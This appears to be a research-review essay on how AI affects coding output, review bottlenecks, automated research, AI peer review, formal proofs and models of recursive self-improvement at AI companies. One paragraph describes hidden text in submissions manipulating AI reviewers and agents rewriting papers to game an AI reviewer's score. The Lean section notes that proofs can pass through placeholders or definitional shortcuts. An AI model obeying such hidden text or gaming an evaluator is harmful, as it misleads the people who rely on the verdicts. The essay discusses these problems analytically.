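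Jellyfish, which supplied the data, had described a preliminary version of the study covering 500 companies. That version also found no significant increase in features shipped, although Jellyfish reported that pull requests were moving through its customers' companies faster. Jellyfish suggested that requirements, design decisions, testing and coordination might limit output, and that some teams were using the time they saved to test more thoroughly.

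### From lines of code to releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured several stages of software production for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so they matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

Developers who had adopted autocomplete, coding agents that work alongside a person, and coding agents that work alone produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but released only 1.3 times as many software versions to users.

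Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other, and they estimate it at 0.25, which is low. For a single stage with equal weights, which are invented here, the formula would be

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where X is the output of the previous stage, H is human effort and Y is the result. The exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. All three quantities start at 1. If X rises to 2.5 while H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.23, and even an unlimited X would raise it to just 1.26. With an elasticity of 1, the same increase in X would give 1.58. Amdahl's formula has a similar ceiling, but here extra input can replace a little of the human effort.

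The estimate depends on human effort being the reason the gains shrink. The largest drop by far, from 17.3 to 2.8, is between lines and commits. It occurs before anyone else reviews the code and may partly reflect long-winded code. The drop from pull requests to releases fits a shortage of reviewers, but a project that publishes a new version every month won't publish more often just because it has more changes to include. Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four marketplaces but no increase in their total use during the first three months, and faster review would do little to change that if people don't want the apps.

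| Study | Pull requests | Review | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues: one company | 2.09 times as many per developer | Twice the load per reviewer, fewer human reviews | Not measured |
| Chen and Stratton: over 700 companies | 23% more | 49% longer until merging | No significant change in completed features |
| Demirer and colleagues: GitHub developers | 2.5 times as many | No direct measure of waiting time | 30% more releases |

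The studies disagree about whether review held output back partly because they measure output differently. At the company He and colleagues studied, a merged pull request counted as success and AI could review it, so the company could raise the number of merges without more human review. Chen and Stratton counted completed features, which also depend on decisions and testing outside the pull request. The age of the code matters too. He and colleagues found a gain of 44 percent after adoption in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, the gain was only 12 percent and was not statistically significant. METR's developers worked on mature projects, where one would expect smaller gains.

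*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests from all the agents it examined merged faster, on average, than those from people. One possible reason is that the agents' changes were narrower. The average also leaves out pull requests that were never merged, and earlier studies that He and colleagues cite found that reviewers accept agents' pull requests less often. In He and colleagues' data, AI-labelled changes took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merging than other changes of the same size by the same author in the same month. This comparison is better for judging how AI affects a review queue, though AI-labelled changes may also be more complex.

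### Research that nobody has read

Code for AI research is under the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter from open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of those without signs of AI use, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share was typically about 8 percentage points lower. This gap disappears when contributors are weighted equally, so a few prolific contributors account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the share fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

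Reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines on all types of pull request, including those without signs of AI use. The rate would also fall if code got longer but had the same number of problems. But the drop is consistent with what happened at He and colleagues' company, where reviewers approved more changes without comment.

The imbalance is larger when agents produce theory. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of agents a field or topic, a collection of papers and instructions to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. In a few weeks, the agents produced material for 45 potential papers on optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, along with proposals for laboratory experiments in chemistry. The subscriptions cost $800 a month, but the first four weeks would have cost more than $15,000 at the providers' metered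 prices.

In the first day of one run, the agents wrote more notes than the two researchers could read in a week. The drafts and other documents come to 1,699 pages, and Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that a full review would take them months. That is plausible, since one reader checking ten pages a day would need 170 working days. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is correct or new. Until the rest is reviewed, the number of papers can't be used to measure scientific progress.

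The researchers had previously built tools that kept a person involved at every step, and concluded that their involvement had mostly made the agents stop and wait. Taking themselves out of the loop raised production but left all the checking for later. This does little harm if most of the output is optional, because they can read the most promising papers and ignore the rest. Checking becomes a bottleneck when the next project depends on a result that nobody has checked.

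Selecting the promising papers also takes work. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe another project in which a semi-automatic search of 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős flagged 212 candidate solutions. Of the 200 graded, 63 were correct and 13 were meaningful.

They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech. Among scientists who saved time with AI, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of that time checking its output. The other 54 percent spent a quarter or less, so someone in that group who saved eight hours would have kept at least six of them. Checking therefore takes substantial time, but many of these scientists still keep most of the time they save.

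Journals and conferences receive the combined output of all these people. NeurIPS received 12,343 submissions in 2023 and 21,575 in 2025, an increase of 75 percent. AAAI-26, another AI conference, sent 22,977 papers for full review. If each had received three four-hour human reviews, the reviewing would have taken about 276,000 hours, or 138 years of full-time work. The field was growing before agents could write papers, so AI is only one possible cause. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite early measurements that link the use of generative AI to 36 to 60 percent more preprints (papers released before peer review), but this may be partly because productive researchers are quicker to use AI.

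Conferences recruit many of their reviewers from among their authors. The supply of reviewers can therefore double along with the number of papers if twice as many people each submit one paper, but not if the same people each submit two.

### Can AI do the reviewing?

Agents could help with this by reviewing work as fast as they write it. AAAI-26 tried this on a large scale by adding one labelled AI review to the human reviews of every paper that went to full review. In software, 80 percent of the companies in Chen and Stratton's sample used some AI review by March 2026.

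So far, AI review hasn't clearly helped the people who use it keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers at a large multinational company and found that those who had adopted AI review didn't report less difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. The adopters may have started with the longest queues, so this doesn't show that AI review is useless. At He and colleagues' company, AI reviewed 84 percent of pull requests, but the queue for careful human review still moved more slowly than before.

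The strongest evidence for AI reviewers comes from reviews of academic papers. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, used 124 papers submitted to a Harvard service that pays experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews, and 88 percent of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high in quality. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, first with the experts' instructions and no tools, then with a special prompt and web access.

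King and Worthington had GPT-5.5 compare AI and human reviews of papers without telling it which were human, and former journal editors judged a sample of the pairs. They report that the AI reviews did better on every criterion, contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human reviews, and cited no invented sources. Because an AI judge may prefer AI writing, they also had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style and checked the claims in each review against the paper under review. Earlier comparisons had mixed results. Across 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did, while two editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews of 40 manuscripts on five of seven criteria.

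This is good evidence that an author who wants comments on a draft should ask an AI, but weaker evidence that an AI can decide which papers to trust. The service told its experts to help the author improve the paper and not to focus on whether it met a particular journal's standard. King and Worthington didn't measure whether the AI's comments led to better papers. A reviewer that sees only the manuscript can't catch results that don't match the experiment's files, a problem Zhang and colleagues often found in their agents' papers.

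Tests with known errors measure checking more directly, and people do badly on them. In controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses that researchers had inserted into a manuscript, and training helped little. Automated checkers with access to a program's run records found nearly all the inserted run failures, but fewer mismatches between the paper and its code. Agents that reviewed student projects reliably caught technical problems but missed problems of interpretation and context. An AI reviewer can therefore be better than a person at some parts of reviewing and still not be fit to do the whole job.

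Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Three reviewers who each found 30 percent of errors independently would find about 66 percent between them, but three copies of a model that miss the same errors find little more than one copy does. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes. A standard formula for the value of n equally correlated votes is

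n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between them. For nine judges to be worth two votes, r must be about 0.44. At that correlation, 100 judges would be worth 2.26 votes and no number of them would be worth more than 2.29. Models from different developers may share fewer errors, which is why Gusev and Bernal Neira had one company's model check work by the other's. Human reviewers share misconceptions too, so the same formula limits them, with a value of r that would have to be measured.

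Some authors will also try to deceive AI reviewers. Studies have found that text hidden in a submission can manipulate a model's verdict. Hidden text is easy to remove, but it is harder to stop an author from having an agent rewrite a paper until the AI reviewer rates it highly. This is the same problem as over-optimising against a reward model. People will have to read some of the papers to check whether the verdicts still reflect their quality.

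### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics has a better substitute for a human reader. In Lean, a proof assistant, the author writes the proof as code, and a small program checks that every step follows the rules of logic. If the proof passes and rests on no unproved assumptions, the formal statement is true unless the checking program is faulty. People can therefore accept that statement without reading a hundred-page proof or trusting the model that wrote it.

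A proof can pass Lean's checker without proving the intended result. Lean has a placeholder that lets an author assume a result and prove it later. In one study that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, an audit rejected 19 of 44 passing proofs for relying on it. This fault is easy to find because Lean can list every assumption a proof uses. In another study, Lean accepted 34 of 71 tasks because of a shortcut in a definition. The shortcut doesn't appear in that list because the proof is valid, but the statement it proves has changed.

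Lean can accept a theorem that is true but covers less than it appears to. For example, it is true that every prime number divisible by four is larger than a million, because no prime number is divisible by four. Lean would accept a proof of this, and someone who saw only the result might think they had learned something about large primes. A real case came up in kinetic theory, the study of how large numbers of particles move. Lean accepted a theorem about a class of functions, and a human reviewer then noticed that, as written, the class contained only the function that is zero everywhere.

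Someone therefore has to check that the formal statement and its definitions match the claim in the paper. This is usually far less work than checking the proof, and agents can do some of it while people recheck a random sample to measure how often the agents are wrong. Formal proof thus removes most of the work of reviewing theorems. It doesn't show whether a theorem is new or worth having, and it can't confirm that an experiment took place or that a benchmark measures what its name suggests. Most machine-learning papers depend on claims about experiments and benchmarks.

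Even after a computer has checked a proof, human review can take longer than all the earlier work. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. About ten thousand agents produced the proof in 88 hours, and writing and checking it in Lean took another 17. Mathematicians were still reviewing the 166-page report when Gusev and Bernal Neira finished their paper later that month. Part of the reviewers' task was to establish that Lean had checked the same statement that OpenAI announced.

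## How much faster research becomes overall: 2026 measurements and models

AI speeds up some steps of research and lengthens the queue at others, so the speedup at any single step doesn't measure how much faster research has become overall. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began publishing measurements of their own research, and economists modeled where the trend might lead. The measurements count different things, and a large figure for one of them can accompany a small change in the pace of research.

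### What the companies count

Claude now writes about 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. This share does not measure how much faster Anthropic produces code. It would be 80 percent if Anthropic produced as much code as before and Claude wrote four fifths of it, but also if engineers wrote as much as before and Claude added four times that amount, making total output five times as high.

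Anthropic also reported that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. That rules out the first case, but it doesn't show how valuable the extra lines were. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that if other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase even code output only up to a limit. For example, if coding takes half of a researcher's time and every finding needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, instant coding could at most double her output, because the other work would then fill her day. Under those assumptions, most of an eightfold rise in code must be extra code per finding. Kwa presents his conclusion as a personal opinion, and colleagues disagree with it. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog includes a guess that even a 90 percent share would leave engineers less than twice as productive, because AI makes it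 easy to write code of very low value.

Anthropic's second measure covers all the work of making its models. The company listed 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing a broken training run, and weighted each by the staff time spent on it. Every month it used Claude to rate how much of each task Claude had done, on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the share of work that Claude "leads" rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. At this level, Claude takes a high-level request and does most of the task, and a person approves the result. None of the work was rated fully automated.

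Claude's ratings exactly matched staff ratings 59 percent of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched each other 35 percent of the time. Claude therefore seems to summarise staff opinion well. But if staff tend to overrate Claude's share, the index will be too high as well.

If the 26% of the work that AI led had taken no human time and nothing else had changed, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1/0.74, or 1.35 times. The real gain could be smaller, because people still write the requests and approve the results, or larger, because AI also collaborated on most of the remaining work.

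OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that completes clearly specified research work under human direction, including work that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whether or not the agent produced anything useful, so the figure measures use rather than progress. The median researcher also spent more than $600 a day on agents at OpenAI's public prices, which is likewise a measure of use.

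OpenAI's figures on task success are more informative. An AI classifier sorted researchers' requests by outcome and by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but a person had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figures exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes. They also don't show whether each intervention took a minute, which would barely slow a researcher down, or an hour, which would use up much of the time the agent saved.

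The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing supply had also grown. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

### An outside estimate of the pace

Another approach is to measure how quickly the finished models improve, rather than looking at individual tasks. From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's records on computing, staff and benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models at about twice its earlier pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto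 freno a la IA* (2026), the comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

The main evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Globaia reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

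Anthropic's earlier estimates were below 2 times. It estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and is 1.4 times if the trend includes other developers' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The 1.4 figure may be more accurate if Anthropic had fallen behind in 2025 and was partly catching up. It may be too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. Most of the test tasks also have clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

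METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. For a doubling in the pace of progress, AI alone would contribute a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Most of this came from AI assisting researchers, since Claude could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR regards these answers as very weak evidence, because employees gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had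 criticised a staff survey for its sample size and framing. Developers in METR's first trial had believed that AI made them faster when it had slowed them down. Even if the 12-fold figure were right, it would be consistent with only a doubling in the pace of progress if most projects were waiting for something other than the employee's own work.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis. His agreement is some evidence for the finding,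 since a company whose chief executive has called for a slower pace gains little from confirming that its own pace has doubled.

The estimate is also relevant to Anthropic's safety rules, which include an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

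After one year of faster progress, research could stay near its present pace or keep accelerating. If AI gave research a single boost, the pace may hold, and 2027 would bring about two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, 2027 would bring four to five years' worth, according to Globaia's summary of a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group calls its analysis highly preliminary. METR's data fit both possibilities, so the choice between them depends on theory.

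### The ceiling that people set

In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many complementary tasks. AI can do a fraction a of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. There are L people, and the computing power that runs AI researchers does the work of X people. The parameter s, between 0 and 1, is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, the same kind of quantity that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. When s is close to 0, the task that gets the least work limits output. When s is closer to 1, more work on one task can partly make up for too little on another.

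If the company puts its people on the tasks that AI can't do, its research capacity is

R = (a^(1/s) · X^(−(1−s)/s) + (1−a)^(1/s) · L^(−(1−s)/s))^(−s/(1−s))

As X grows without limit, the first term shrinks to zero because its exponent is negative. Only the people's term remains, and it sets a ceiling:

L(1 − a)^(−1/(1−s))

When half the tasks are automated, everyone can move to the other half, so each of those tasks gets twice as much human work. The ceiling is therefore twice the original capacity when s is close to 0. Tadepalli's baseline for s is 0.61, which makes the exponent about 2.56 and raises the ceiling to about 5.9 times the original capacity.

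| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling as s approaches 0 | Ceiling at s = 0.61 | Capacity at s = 0.61 with ten researcher-equivalents of computing per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.4 times | 2.2 times | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times | 4.3 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times | 11 times |

The first row uses the share of work that Claude led at Anthropic in August, but only as an illustration, because the model requires AI to do its tasks without human help. The ceiling of 370 in the last row is out of reach because one person and ten researcher-equivalents can't do more than 11 people's work, however the company divides the tasks. People are the main limit while AI can do only a few tasks, but once it can do nearly all of them, the limit is how much AI work the chips can supply.

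Nobody has measured s inside an AI company. Tadepalli took 0.61 from an Epoch AI model of automation, and values of this kind draw on how capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. With half the tasks automated, the ceiling on the speedup rises from 2 times to about 59 times across Tadepalli's range for s, which runs from 0 to 0.83.

Progress may not speed up as much as capacity grows, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The model accounts for this by raising capacity to a power λ of at most 1. With an invented λ of 0.5, multiplying capacity by 4.3 would speed up progress by a factor of about 2.1. The same capacity also produces slower progress as researchers use up the easy ideas.

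For progress to keep accelerating with a fixed number of people and chips, AI in the model would have to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which raises the ceiling. It would also have to become more efficient quickly enough, so that the same chips did more work. Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which is the number of times the ceiling or efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Both returns must exceed 1. The baseline estimates are 3.45 for the ceiling and 1.07 for efficiency. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of runaway progress. The more robust result is that efficiency gave the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

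To reach 3.45, Tadepalli infers the automated share of research from METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Tadepalli makes the strong assumption that AI can do every task shorter than this horizon and none longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. But in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents completed days of engineering and failed at judging whether a small test gave enough evidence to drop an idea. If people have to keep making such judgements however long the horizon grows, the ceiling will rise much more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

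### When progress sustains itself

Anthropic uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "We are not there yet". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one that AI can keep up without more people or more computing. This can happen before AI has automated all research, but full automation doesn't guarantee it, because new ideas may become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them.

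Their condition follows one turn of the feedback loop. Research makes algorithms more efficient, so that the same computing trains a better model, and the better model speeds up research. The loop sustains itself if the product of three effects exceeds 1:

(return to research) × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points from better algorithms) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the first effect by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the result is 1. They estimate the third effect at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The second effect must then be at least 1/6.5, so each point on the index has to make research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

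At that threshold, tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the index by about seven points. That increase triples research effort, which is enough to triple efficiency again.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point of the index. Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain from Claude in 2026, and the index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9 percent per point, because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. At that rate, tripling efficiency multiplies research effort by only 1.9, and the next turn of the loop multiplies it by 1.4, so the acceleration fades.

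This calculation is rough, with errors in both directions. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. It also covers only the engineers' work, while research depends on computing as well. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points have probably added more than the first.

The threshold is uncertain too. The estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year comes from a 2024 study, and Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate of tenfold. With a tenfold gain, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 percent, below the estimated 9. Faster growth in research effort would push the threshold back up. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The comparison of 9 with 15 percent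 is therefore too uncertain to show that the loop is too weak. In a note on the paper, METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill write that they can't rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has doubled is consistent with an estimate below the threshold, because AI can double the pace while a company keeps adding people and chips, even if progress would slow again once the company stopped adding them. Cunningham and Whitfill also worked on the Anthropic assessment, so the two results are not fully independent.

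### When computing becomes the bottleneck

Tadepalli's model includes the computing needed to run AI researchers but leaves out the computing needed for experiments. A hypothetical company has 100 researchers, who can each prepare and interpret five experiments a week, and enough chips to run 1,000 experiments a week. Its researchers limit it to 500. If agents double what each researcher can handle, the company runs 1,000 experiments and uses all its chips. Doubling the researchers' capacity again adds no experiments, but it can still help if the agents use the extra time to choose better experiments or find smaller ones that answer the same question.

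The size of the experiments matters as much as their number. If the company moves to larger models and each useful experiment needs five times as much computing, the same chips can run only 200 a week. Computing is then the bottleneck even before the company starts using agents.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily computing and research labour can replace each other. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. The two are substitutes if companies respond to such a change by buying much more computing per employee, and complements if the mix hardly changes. An elasticity of substitution above 1 means that AI researchers could largely make up for a fixed supply of computing, while an elasticity below 1 means that the fixed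 supply would eventually hold them back.

Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58 between researchers and raw computing, which would make them strong substitutes. They then replaced raw computing with the number of experiments near the size of the leading models that a company could afford. Those models had grown so quickly that the cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages. This measure gave an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would contribute nothing.

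The data don't show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computing, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not change their estimates, but both could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. They warn that the second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

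Which of the two measures to use depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. Karpathy's 20 changes carried over from a 12-layer to a 24-layer model, which is encouraging, but both models are tiny by commercial standards. Agents can run thousands of small tests on a fixed supply of chips where such tests are reliable, but if an idea has to be tried near full size, adding agents mostly lengthens the list of untested ideas.

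OpenAI's experience in August is consistent with a shortage of chips. When security restrictions cut the computing that researchers could use for experiments with its Astra model by 59 percent within a week, experiments with other models used about 85 percent of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had other experiments ready to run. This doesn't show how much another chip would have added to progress, because the replacement experiments may have been less valuable. METR found no evidence at Anthropic of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in the conclusion.

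A company can also buy more chips, and better AI helps to pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with a technological one, in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns to ideas. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produced a singularity, meaning growth without limit, within six years. The simulation starts with software research already fully automated, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported, so it doesn't predict when that would happen.

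Including the economic loop also changes how far the estimates are from the threshold. At 9 percent per index point, the research loop in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation has a strength of about 0.56, and it would need a strength of 1 to sustain itself on its own. In the version of their model that includes the economy, other loops could supply the remaining 0.44. These would work more slowly, because a company first has to earn or raise money and then wait for chips and data centres.

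### Why the models disagree

The models make different assumptions about how much of a researcher's work AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that AI does some tasks but never quite all of them, so people remain a limit. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI is already a perfect substitute for human researchers, which leaves computing as the possible limit. Tadepalli's assumption is closer to the situation in 2026, while Whitfill and Wu's describes a later stage. A company could move from one stage to the other, so evidence that people are the bottleneck now doesn't rule out a shortage of computing later.

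The models also differ on whether faster progress lasts. Most describe the state of the field by a single number, so an improvement found by an agent counts the same as one found by a person. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can reach only the lower branches. Suppose agents can find 60 percent of the remaining improvements. They find most of these in a short burst, and progress then returns to the speed at which people find the other 40 percent. A better AI model can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't, which sets off another burst. If developers release new AI models every few months, the bursts could blend together and look like lasting acceleration. The acceleration would be real only if each generation of agents found improvements large enough to extend the next generation's reach still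 further.

The overnight searches behave much like the robot, since SkyPilot's agent made most of its progress in its early runs. But each search covers one small program, and a company that trains large models can look for improvements in many more places, including the data, the training tasks and the software that runs the chips. Some of these offer only limited gains. For example, if a kernel already uses half of the chip's capacity, no agent can make it more than twice as fast.

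Cunningham and colleagues add that AI may improve quickly at the narrow skills that make algorithms more efficient, but more slowly at work that is harder to check. Research could then speed itself up with much less effect on the rest of the economy. METR's estimate rests mostly on well-defined tasks, so the observed doubling could include a good deal of this narrow progress.

More data from the companies could narrow these disagreements. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public figures on how much AI developers spend on running AI researchers, compared with staff and experiments. Tadepalli's model would benefit most from better measurements of how quickly AI becomes cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Knowing that rate would remove about 45 percent of the model's uncertainty about whether progress can sustain itself, more than all the other inputs combined. The best test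 of the computing bottleneck would randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing, but it would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling the researchers would add little by itself but a lot when combined with more computing, experiments are already the bottleneck.

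## When a human check is worth its delay

When people limit the pace of a process, the simplest remedy is to remove them. Engineers tried this in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits decades before AI companies did, but they usually kept someone to watch the automatic system and take over in an emergency. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why that person's job can be harder than it was before automation.

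Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has only watched the controls for a year may handle them like a beginner, just when a fault calls for unusual skill. The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to form one, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that long. The first supervisors of automated plants had experience running them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated systems were relying on this experience, which later generations would never acquire. Similarly, engineers who review agents' code today mostly learned to judge code by writing it.

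Watching is also difficult, as experiments had found that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. A traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge called monitoring "an impossible task" when the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, who then has no good way to tell when a decision is wrong.

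Automation bias adds to the problem, because people who trust a machine may follow its wrong advice or miss a fault when it raises no alarm. This trust is often reasonable, since a reviewer who has read 199 sound changes in a row can expect the next one to be sound and has little reason to read it closely. People also err by trusting machines too little. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a summary of a medical journal article, reports that 75 percent of studies of algorithmic advice found some reluctance to take it, with the strongest reluctance among experts.

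### When people make the answer worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.64 higher than people alone in Hedges' g, which is roughly the number of standard deviations between two averages. But it scored 0.23 lower than whichever of the two did better alone.

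Much depended on who was better to begin with. Where people did better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI did better, the combination fell 0.54 below the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems a person made the final decision, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. Two tasks from one earlier study, with the same design and equally accurate AI, fit this explanation:

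| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

If people and the AI had made their mistakes independently, exactly one of them would have been right on about 48 percent of the hotel reviews. To reach their overall accuracy of 69 percent, the participants would have had to side with the right one in about 60 percent of those cases. Always siding with the AI would have raised that to 69 percent. For the birds, the same calculation shows participants choosing correctly in 86 percent of such cases, compared with 61 percent if they had always kept their own answer.

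Vaccaro and colleagues found that telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference, but the kind of task did. Combinations lost 0.27 on decisions between fixed options and gained 0.19 when people had to create something, although the gain rests on only 34 results and could be chance. Their results varied widely, and nearly all the experiments they covered are older than the language models now in use. Fortune (2025) describes a study of beauty advertisements in which even a creative task went best without people. Pictures made entirely by AI raised click-through rates by 19 percent and did better than human-made pictures that an AI had edited.

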